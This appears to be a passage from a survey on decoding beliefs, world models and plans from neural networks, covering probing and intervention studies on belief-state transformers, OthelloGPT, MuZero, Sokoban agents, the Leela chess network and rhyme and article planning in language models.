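One of their examples is a process that repeats three steps: a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each step a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is 0. The "0" step always produces it (1/3 × 1 = 1/3), the random step produces it half the time (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6), and the "1" step never does. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 gives a 2/3 chance that the "1" step is next and a 1/3 chance that the "0" step is next. If the second digit is 1, it must have come from the "1" step, because the "0" step can't produce a 1. The observer is then certain that the random step comes next.

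If the digits had been 1 and then 0, the same calculation shows that the next step is equally likely to be the "0" step or the "1" step. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the sequence so far is 0, 1 or 1, 0, but the probabilities for the digit after that differ. It is certain to be 0 after 0, 1, and has a 75% chance of being 1 after 1, 0. A belief state therefore contains expectations beyond the next token, which makes it a natural target for anyone trying to read predictions.

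For a process with three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. In one such process, Mess3, the beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token of this process and fitted a linear regression from its 64-number activations to the correct beliefs. The regression's outputs formed the same fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression couldn't fit just any set of beliefs.

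Mess3 is a weak test of whether the network represents more than the next token, because beliefs that are far apart in the triangle also give different next-token predictions. A better test is a process that produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the beliefs decoded from the network closely followed the distances between the correct beliefs (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (0.31). The final layer alone didn't contain this arrangement, so the researchers had to combine activations from all the layers. A decoder that reads only the last layer could therefore miss expectations about later events.

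An exact belief about a large environment would require a great many numbers. Five independent parts with three possible states each have 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 combinations, and a belief over them needs 242 numbers. Separate beliefs about each part need only 5 × 2 = 10. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on the outputs of five such parts, merged into single tokens. About ten dimensions came to account for 95% of the variation in its activations, and each part had its own directions, at right angles to the others.

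This makes decoding easier, since researchers can look for one part at a time. But the networks also began with separate beliefs when the parts weren't independent, even though this made their predictions worse. Separate beliefs can't represent, for example, that either the key is in the drawer or the door is open, but not both. Researchers who decoded such a network on the assumption that it held a full, correct belief would credit it with knowledge it lacked.

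### Beliefs in ordinary text

These experiments used artificial tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. While a language model wrote ordinary-looking text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions, changing direction about every 20 tokens. The directions formed a ring, and each change went to one of the two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a smaller network on the text alone. An ideal observer who knew the ring and the first model's exact probabilities could identify the current direction 76.2% of the time. A linear probe on the small network identified it 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and the probe's estimates of the ideal observer's beliefs had an *R*² of 0.49.

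A comparison network was trained on text with the same eight directions, but in which each direction could change to any of the other seven. Its probe still reached an *R*² of 0.41 on text from the ring, so most of the original network's score came from recognising the current direction by its effect on the words. Only about 0.08 of the score seems to come from learning which direction could follow which, and this advantage disappeared when Jerpelea tested only the text before the first change.

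*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a pretrained language model forms beliefs about the average and spread of a series of random numbers. When the numbers switched to a different average, the model's estimate of the average adapted quickly, while its estimate of the spread grew and took about 300 tokens to settle. The activations lay along curved surfaces, so pushing them in a straight line could produce a state that never occurs naturally. Findings like these still cover only narrow cases. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compared small transformers with exact Bayesian answers, but leaves open whether large models trained on natural text form similar structures. Its sequel, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), found a direction in large language models that tracks how uncertain their next-token predictions are, which is much less than a belief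 about what the possibilities are.

### Local rules and incoherent maps

The Othello result can also be interpreted as evidence of many local rules rather than a simple model of the board. Mitchell describes a 2024 blog post by students, "OthelloGPT Learned a Bag Of Heuristics", which reports that single units in the network follow very local rules. Roughly, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. Individual rules are sometimes wrong and can contradict one another, but together they nearly always give the right board. Mitchell compares them to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions quite well without a simple underlying model, and doubts that such rules would carry over to a 10×10 board.

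This objection concerns how the network works out the board. A world model includes both the state of the environment and how that state changes. The interventions are strong evidence for the state, because the network's moves fit the altered board however it worked out the original one. They are much weaker evidence that the network has a compact version of the game's rules. Local rules are good enough for reading the present position as long as they give correct answers. They may fail in unfamiliar positions, so we should trust the reading less there.

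Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model can make nearly perfect predictions without tracking anything. In a version of Connect-4, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, almost every move is legal, so a program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

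They therefore propose two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, there should be a continuation that the model allows after only one of them. The random program fails the second test because it treats all positions alike.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models chose a valid turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their activations also seemed to encode the taxi's current location. But the street map implied by the models' routes contained streets in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist, and the models did much worse when forced to take detours.

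A probe could therefore give the right location while the model was badly wrong about where the next street led. Someone who used the decoded location and a real map to infer the model's predictions would sometimes get them wrong.

In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues made a similar point about physics. They trained a model on the orbits of planets, which it predicted very accurately, and then looked at how it extrapolated from a small amount of data on a new task. If the model had learned Newton's mechanics, its guesses about forces should have followed Newton's law, but the force law recovered from those guesses was nonsense.

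One reasonable reply is that the results of such tests depend on the training data. The Othello network trained on random games passed Vafa and colleagues' tests, while the one trained on championship games failed. Li and colleagues' probes had also been less accurate for championship games. Good players avoid most legal moves, just as taxis avoid most routes, so a network that learns from them needs to represent less of what the rules allow. Baltieri and colleagues, whose hidden coin appeared earlier, call this kind of model "support-restricted", meaning that it covers the interactions that happen and may omit or misrepresent the rest.

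The tests of continuations also use a model's outputs, which can understate what its activations contain. Emami and colleagues' planners gave almost no probability to many valid actions that could be identified as valid from their activations. A model may fail an output test because it lacks the information or because it doesn't use the information when choosing what to output. The second explanation is less plausible for the taxi models, which did badly on detours even though they needed the information there.

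*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that a network's built-in biases influence which kind of world model it learns. It contrasts Kepler's description of the shape of an orbit with Newton's account of the forces that cause it. If a network learned only Kepler's description, we might still be able to read its prediction of where a planet will be tomorrow, but we couldn't rely on the network to predict what would happen if a new planet appeared.

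### What an agent's choices imply

Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that general agents contain world models. Their proof infers an agent's predictions from a series of choices it makes. Suppose we want to know how likely a robot thinks it is that a sticky door will open when pushed. We give the robot a goal that it must start by pressing one of two buttons. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times in the next 20 pushes, and if it presses the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times.

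A good agent presses the button for the likelier alternative. If the true probability is 35%, the chance of at most 6 openings is about 42%, so the agent should press right when *k* = 6. The chance of at most 7 is about 60%, so it should press left when *k* = 7. We can infer a probability of roughly 7/20, or 35%, from the point where its choice switches. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of how the environment changes.

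For a true probability *P*, Cifuentes states the original bound on the error as

error ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))],

where *n* is the length of the goals the agent can handle and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible success rate. With *P* = 0.35, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth. Making the error ten times smaller requires goals about a hundred times longer.

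The original theorem needs an enormous range of goals, but Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough. For agents that choose partly at random, the extended proof requires δ to be below one half. The theorem also extends to partly hidden environments. Surprisingly, near-optimal choices there reveal how the hidden states change even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent must know the odds to choose the right button. After choosing, it can move at random and may reach a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that the result might no longer hold if the agent also had to be quick.

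The theorem helps explain the taxi results. A model that fails when it has to take a detour isn't near-optimal on a wide range of goals, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it has a coherent map.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a decoder would find anything. A huge table listing the best first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem as well as a network that simulates its surroundings. We could recover the probability that the door opens from either one, but the table has no internal state that represents the door.

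## Can the expected future be read from game-playing networks?

Researchers have decoded upcoming moves from several game-playing networks, in one case about 50 steps before they happened. Agents with a module built to predict should be the easiest to read, but the information a decoder can recover depends on what the module was trained to predict.

### Agents with a built-in model

MuZero, a program from DeepMind, learned to play Go, chess and Atari video games although nobody gave it the rules. It has three networks:

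*s* = *h*(observation)

(reward, *s*′) = *g*(*s*, action)

(move probabilities, value) = *f*(*s*)

MuZero uses three learned functions. The first turns the current board or screen into an internal state *s*. The second, *g*, predicts the reward and the next state *s*′ after an action. The third suggests promising moves and estimates how well things will turn out. To choose a move, MuZero applies *g* repeatedly along many possible lines of play, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, and favours the move that the search explored most.

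MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves, as He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) explain in *What model does MuZero learn?*. Its predicted states therefore need not resemble boards. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that the states *g* predicted lay in a completely different region from those *h* computed along the same run of play, so a decoder trained on one kind of state could fail on the other.

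Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, got round this by training new MuZero networks with a decoder trained to reconstruct the board or screen from each state. They used two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They then gave *g* the agent's actual actions, ran it up to 20 steps ahead, and compared the reconstructions with the actual boards and screens.

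In the board games, the drawings were good for a few steps and blurry by step 20. The Atari drawings were worse, especially for small moving objects, and deteriorated sharply beyond five steps, the furthest ahead the network was trained to predict. The comparison isn't quite even, because a network given every move in Gomoku only has to add the stones, while the ghosts in Ms. Pacman move by themselves. In Breakout, the decoder couldn't draw the ball even from the present state, so the ball's absence from the drawings of future screens is weak evidence about what the network predicted.

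Training adjusted the network to suit this decoder, so the decoder isn't a probe. In Breakout, the drawings were mostly wrong until Guei and colleagues gave the drawing task a large weight in training. Adding the decoder had no consistent effect on how well the networks played, so an ordinary MuZero apparently doesn't need states from which a decoder could draw the screen.

MuZero also tolerates large errors in its predictions, because its search averages the values of many predicted states and some of the errors cancel out. In Gomoku, the search explored impossible positions, such as those reached by playing on after someone had won. The decoded boards for these positions were blurry, but the estimate of who had won stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. A predicted state can therefore give a good reading of the result even when the board decoded from it is poor.

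Jinke He and colleagues measured the errors in MuZero's predicted rewards in Breakout and two simple control tasks. The errors were close to zero at short horizons and grew with the horizon, up to the limit of five or ten steps. They were also larger for sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to choose. When the researchers removed the learned move preferences that normally guide the search, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the three tasks. MuZero's predictions are thus most reliable for the actions it would probably take, and a poor guide to what would happen if it did something unusual.

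The internal states of the Dreamer agents are easier to turn into images. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that Dreamer is trained to reconstruct the pixels of each observation from its internal state. Researchers can therefore use the agent's own decoder to draw a predicted state, though the image may include background details that don't influence what the agent does. Dreamer learns to act from sequences that its model generates, and this works even in complicated worlds. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the third version was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, and *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that the fourth collected diamonds after learning only from recorded play.

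A built-in model also makes the agent's future actions easier to predict. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained a predictor of an agent's next five actions in the puzzle game Sokoban, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. Given the board and the current action, the predictor was correct 40% of the time for MuZero. It was correct 87% of the time when it also received the line of play that MuZero's search had explored most. MuZero may still depart from that line, because it searches again after every step.

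The agents' plans still helped predict their behaviour when the world model behind the plans was poor. In one test, Chung and colleagues gave the agents a much smaller world model, which in one example predicted that a box would pass through a wall. Predictions based on the agents' plans generally lost less accuracy than predictions made by simulating other agents in a similarly poor model. A plan based on a false expectation is still a good guide to what the agent will do.

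### A Sokoban agent with no built-in model

In Sokoban, the player must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck. One careless push can make a level unsolvable, so a player who looks ahead has a large advantage.

Bush and colleagues studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent, a recurrent network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. Each of its three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates them three times, in steps called ticks, before each move. The agent learned from reward alone and has no module for predicting the board. But earlier work had found that it solved more levels if it had to wait before moving, which suggested that it was using the time to plan.

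If the agent was planning, its plan might consist of facts about individual squares. Bush and colleagues chose two such facts: which side the agent will next enter a square from, and which way it will next push a box off that square. Each has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never).

Their simplest probes, the 1×1 probes, received only the 32 numbers for a single square, so each had 160 weights. The baseline was the same kind of probe applied to the raw observation of that square. Because "never" is by far the most common label, the researchers scored each of the five values separately and averaged the results. The probes on the network's activations did far better than the baseline at all three layers. Giving the probes the surrounding 3×3 patch hardly improved them, although it helped the baseline considerably. The network therefore seems to store information about a square's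 future at that square's position in its activations.

The baseline is weak, however. The raw observation of one square shows whether it contains a wall, a box or a target, but nothing about the rest of the board, so no probe could work out a route from it. Beating this baseline shows that the network has brought information from elsewhere to that square. The predictor in Chung and colleagues' study was a tougher comparison, because it received the whole board as input and could do substantial computation itself. Adding a DRC agent's activations improved its action predictions only moderately. Much of what the 1×1 probes find could thus be computed from the board, but the probes are too simple to have computed it themselves.

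The decoded plans also developed over time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. During those ticks, the plans matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely. In individual levels, the planned routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced an unworkable route with a longer one that worked.

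A closer match with later behaviour doesn't prove that the plans improved, since an agent that settled on a bad plan would also become easier to predict. But waiting does help the agent solve levels. When Bush and colleagues tested versions of the network saved during training, those with more readable plans also gained more from waiting.

### Changing the Sokoban agent's plan

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally chose the short one. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for squares along the short route, and its vector for a move such as "down" at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the two routes were for the agent to walk, and in another 200 they were for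 a box to be pushed along. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's path: probe | Box's path: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates varied widely between sets of random directions. For the agent's path at layer 3, the five random sets averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, which is possible only if at least one set worked in well over half of the levels. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can make the agent leave it, and the long route is the only alternative in these levels. The result for boxes at layer 3 is therefore the most convincing, because random directions almost never worked there.

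In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar DRC agent on much harder levels. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they occurred. Its F1 score, which also counts false alarms, was 86.4%, compared with 72.3% for the probe for the agent's own direction.

The two probes differed much more when the researchers used them to change the agent's behaviour. Changing the decoded direction of a box made the agent act accordingly in 49.3% of cases. In some of the failures, the new direction would have left the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%. For the agent's own direction, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. Probes for which box the agent would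 move next and which target it would fill next had even less effect.

Differences between the experiments may explain why Bush and colleagues, by contrast, could redirect the agent's path more than 90% of the time. In their levels, the agent could reach the same boxes by either route, so the new path was compatible with its plan for the boxes. They also changed several squares and repeated the changes at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square at a time, in levels where a different step would often conflict with the rest of the network's plan. The network may derive the agent's path from its planned box moves. If so, a decoder can read the path accurately, but changing the path has little effect while the planned box moves stay the same.

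The decoded plan also helps explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was 51% when such a circle began, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes, and the score then rose faster than usual while the agent walked. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent apparently walks in circles to gain time when its plan is incomplete, so the decoded plan is related to when the agent acts as well as to what it does.

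Researchers disagree about how the agent arrives at its plan, although a plan can be readable even if nobody knows how the network made it. Bush and colleagues think the process strongly resembles a search that works from both ends and evaluates the routes it finds. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network holds several plans at once and compares their values, but they have low confidence in this result.

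### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network receives a position and chooses a move in a single pass, so any looking ahead has to happen within its 15 layers.

They used puzzles with one winning line and kept only those that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, which left about 22,500 of 900,000. In these studies, a "move" is one player's turn, so the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's next move.

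The probe for the third move compares pairs of squares. Given the square where the first move lands, it scores each square *y* as a possible landing place for the third:

score(*y*) = (*U* *h<sub>y</sub>*) · (*V* *h*<sub>first</sub>) + *c*.

Here *h<sub>y</sub>* and *h*<sub>first</sub> are the activations for the two squares, and training sets the matrices *U* and *V* and the constant *c*. The best probe was right 92% of the time, while probes on a random network reached 15%. A decoder given the board and the first move would be a stronger baseline than a random network, as a similar decoder was for the image-editing network in the first section.

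The stronger evidence comes from interventions. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activation for one square with its value from the changed position. Doing this at the tenth layer for the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the average reduction was only 0.55.

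They also found a path by which this information reaches the first move. Transformers move information between positions with components called attention heads, which compute a weight for every pair of positions. In one head, a single weight controls how much information flows from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect.

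Changing the activation for the landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, perhaps because the reply was usually obvious in these puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports a similar result for later replies, although probes could find some information about them. The best causal evidence in chess is therefore about Leela's own future moves, which are closer to intentions than to predictions about the world.

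Cruz extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are Leela's third and fourth. The probes were less accurate for later moves, and Cruz describes their accuracy for the seventh move as "considerably low, but still non-negligible" compared with a random network. The results also depended heavily on the type of position, including whether it led to checkmate and which moves landed on the same square.

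In another experiment, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, to which Leela gave roughly equal chances. Disrupting the network's activity at the square for the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. This suggests that the network considers more than one future before choosing a move, but Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching instead of planning.

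### When look-ahead doesn't decide the move

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela got wrong, including those mentioned in the first section, where the middle layers rank a winning move first but the final layers replace it. Sandmann and colleagues identified these "forgotten" puzzles with the logit lens, a technique that passes each layer's activations directly to the network's output stage to show roughly what the network would play if the later layers contributed nothing. Using selection rules similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

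In the forgotten puzzles, Leela apparently still computed the continuation of the winning move, even though it didn't play that move. Probes identified the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and disrupting the squares and the attention head had similar effects in both groups.

In 87.3% of the puzzles, the winning line that Leela rejected involved giving up material, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers shift towards moves that keep Leela's own king safe and reduce the opponent's threats. When they changed the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

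This is good evidence that a preference for safe play helps to override the look-ahead, but the intervention isn't very specific. In a general collection of puzzles, it also led Leela to solve 34.4% of those for which no layer had found the answer. The intervention may therefore make Leela play more boldly in general, which tends to help in puzzles.

Leela's network learns to match how often a full search explores each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have favoured the solution, but they probably never came up in training. The preference for safety presumably works well in ordinary games and carries over to unusual positions, where it leads to worse moves.

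A correctly decoded line of play may therefore be one that the network computed but did not choose. The decoding shows only what would follow if Leela played a particular move.

### Why these games are unusually easy to read

Sokoban and chess have small boards and fixed rules, so researchers can list what each square might contain and what might happen there next. A program can record what happened or calculate the best line of play. Researchers can also design a level with exactly two routes, or remove a single piece, and know how the right answer changes.

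The networks' layout helps just as much, because both Leela and the DRC agent have a separate set of activations for each square. This is why a probe with 160 weights can be enough in Sokoban, and why Jenner and colleagues could test the important squares one by one in chess.

Even in these small worlds, an agent may not represent a future event that has no bearing on its reward. Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square of the Sokoban board blue, which had no effect on the game, and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five steps. Adding the DRC agent's activations to the board and current action didn't improve the prediction, probably because tracking the blue square didn't help the agent earn reward. MuZero's plans did improve the prediction, but the researchers had trained its world model to predict everything on the board.

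## Do language models hold readable plans for later words and actions?

A language model writes one token at a time, and its basic training rewards only the prediction of the next one. In principle it could write without ever settling on anything further ahead. But the right next word often depends on a later one. In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The best possible prediction adds up the probabilities of all the nouns that take "an":

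Pr("an") = Σ Pr(noun), over nouns that start with a vowel sound.

If the next noun has a 70% chance of being "accountant" and a 30% chance of being "bookkeeper", a model should give the article "an" before it a probability of 70%. So even training a model to predict only the next token gives it some reason to work out a later word early. Experiments show that language models do this over a few words, and that some do it over a line of verse. There is much less evidence of longer plans.

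### When a later word is readable but not planned

A probe can often identify later text from a model's current activations, but this alone doesn't show that the model has a plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, although the model never needs to look beyond the next number. They therefore count a model as planning only if it has an internal state that represents the later word and causes the model to write both that word (forward planning) and words that lead up to it (backward planning).

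A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas". If deleting that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model was planning forward. But it would probably have written "is" whatever the capital was, so this isn't backward planning, in which the planned word influences the words leading up to it.

In ordinary text, hints about later words fade quickly with distance. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on passages from a general text collection. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only how common each token was. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also reports a steep decline.

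Broader facts about the coming text can be read further ahead. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) write 2,000 stories. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Linear probes on the activations at the end of an event predicted the types of at least the next four events better than guessing from how often each type occurs overall. But the probes clearly beat predictors that used the text of the story so far only for the next event. For later events, a probe may be detecting the kind of story, since a romance will keep producing changes in relationships.

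The probes' advantage in predicting the next event doesn't prove there is a plan either. When Jung and colleagues pushed activations along the probe's direction for relationship events, the share of such events in one model's stories changed, but only when the pushes were strong. In another model, where the probe had predicted the next event about as well, the share didn't change as intended.

### "An" before "accountant"

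Hanna and Ameisen tested how five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, choose between "a" and "an". All five got "a" right more than 80% of the time, but only the largest did so for "an". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", which is the safer guess for a model that can't predict the noun.

To look for a plan, the researchers used transcoders, extra networks that stand in for parts of each layer and break their computation into separate features. This let them trace which features influence which. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and these strengthened features for writing "an". When the right article was "an", switching off such features made "an" less likely in cases a model had got right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases a model had got wrong. Boosting random features didn't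 help. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

One simpler explanation is that the features for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly. But when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, the effect became much weaker, so a good part of it must pass through them. Another is that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit. This is less likely in a second task, which began "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The choice between "is" and "are" depends on the number that follows, and the largest model planned for that number too. Smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

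The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also had planning features, but far fewer were active when the models chose wrongly. The ability therefore seems to develop gradually as models get larger. In these tasks, though, the planned word comes immediately after the word it affects.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Anthropic found evidence that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it starts writing the line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The researchers had expected the model to find a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word affected the words before it as well as the rhyme. The researchers found features for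 planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They used a method that translates activations into sentences. The translation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted the edited text back into an activation, and pushed the model in that direction. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

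Smaller models may improvise the same rhyme. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) proposed formal criteria for distinguishing planning from improvisation. To count as a plan for a later token, a feature must promote that token when researchers pass it directly to the model's output stage. Subtracting the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the text. The researchers excluded cases where the later token is already in the prompt or where subtracting the feature produces nonsense.

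Given the carrot line, Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features met the criteria. The features for "habit" began to influence the output only just before the model wrote the word. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item of each entry, which the code refers to as item 1. A feature for this "1" influenced the model's choice to write a comma eight tokens before the "1". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

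Hanna and Ameisen's results for rhyming were mostly negative. Their largest model rhymed about 60% of couplets. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, but the changes didn't help set up the new rhyme. While the researchers kept steering the model towards that rhyme, the model was as likely to produce it after the original words as after the new ones.

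The traced features suggest that this is because the model writes most of the second line with little planning, until features that detect the approaching end of the line cause it to look back to the first line for the sound it needs. Only a few couplets had features that seemed to represent a plan for a short phrase, such as "in the night".

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single position near the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without the intervention. A similar intervention at the end of a question changed the noun in the answer and shifted the choice between "a" and "an" before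 it.

Maar and colleagues tested the words leading up to the rhyme by removing the first line and the final word, then having the model complete what was left. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the line it was meant to rhyme with. They conclude that models with at least a billion parameters plan, and that the smaller of these plan more weakly.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so it could still push the model towards the original rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed it, which makes a weak effect easier to detect, but their test may also pick up shared subject matter. An average over lines ending in "light" and "night" contains the words' meanings as well as their sound. A line about lamps or evenings will tend to end in one of these words even if the model did not plan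 the rhyme.

### Where the plan sits

Where researchers change the activations also matters. If a model attends to the last word of the first line whenever it produces a rhyme, changing the activation at that word will change the rhyme even if the model has not planned ahead. An effect at the line break is more revealing, because the model must have moved information about the rhyme there before starting the second line.

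Ma and Rui compared the two positions. They replaced the original activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme and counted how often the model produced the new rhyme. The table gives the results for four of their models when they replaced the activations at every layer.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
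| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three of the largest models, but only Gemma 3 27B relied on that information to produce the rhyme. In that model, control over the rhyme moves from the line's last word to the line break at about layer 30 of 62, and five attention heads carry most of the information there. In the other two, a probe at the line break would accurately read information that the model hardly uses.

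These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. Ma and Rui also counted any word with the right sound as a success. The line break in Gemma 3 27B may therefore contain only the sound the line should end in, not a chosen word like Haiku's "rabbit".

### A language model finding its way through a grid

To plan a route, an agent has to represent where it is and where it is going. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for both representations in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The agent receives a grid as text, with symbols for the walls, the goal and its own position. It writes some reasoning and then moves one cell up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 cells and from open spaces to mazes.

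The researchers recorded activations at three tokens just before the reasoning and three just after it. Their probe took an activation and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted what was in that cell. Repeating this for every cell produced a map. Using activations from before the reasoning, an MLP probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. Its best result was 75.7%, on 11×11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39.1%.

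The decoded map was blurred. The probe usually labelled the agent's and the goal's true cells correctly, but it also gave neighbouring cells the same labels. Its single best guess for either position was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids. The probe did worse on walls.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes this map non-linearly, but the comparison with the linear probe doesn't establish that. For each possible label, a linear probe with these inputs computes

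score = *w*·*h* + *ax* + *by* + *c*,

where *h* is the activation and *x* and *y* are the coordinates. The coordinates have the same effect on the score whatever the activation is. To recognise the agent's cell, the probe would have to check whether *x* and *y* match a position stored in *h*, and a weighted sum can't make that comparison. The linear probe would therefore do badly even if the activation stored the position in a perfectly linear form. A fairer test would train a linear probe to give the agent's row and column from the activation alone.

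The agent's actions mostly agree with the decoded maps. Arghal and colleagues computed the shortest routes on each decoded map and found that 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

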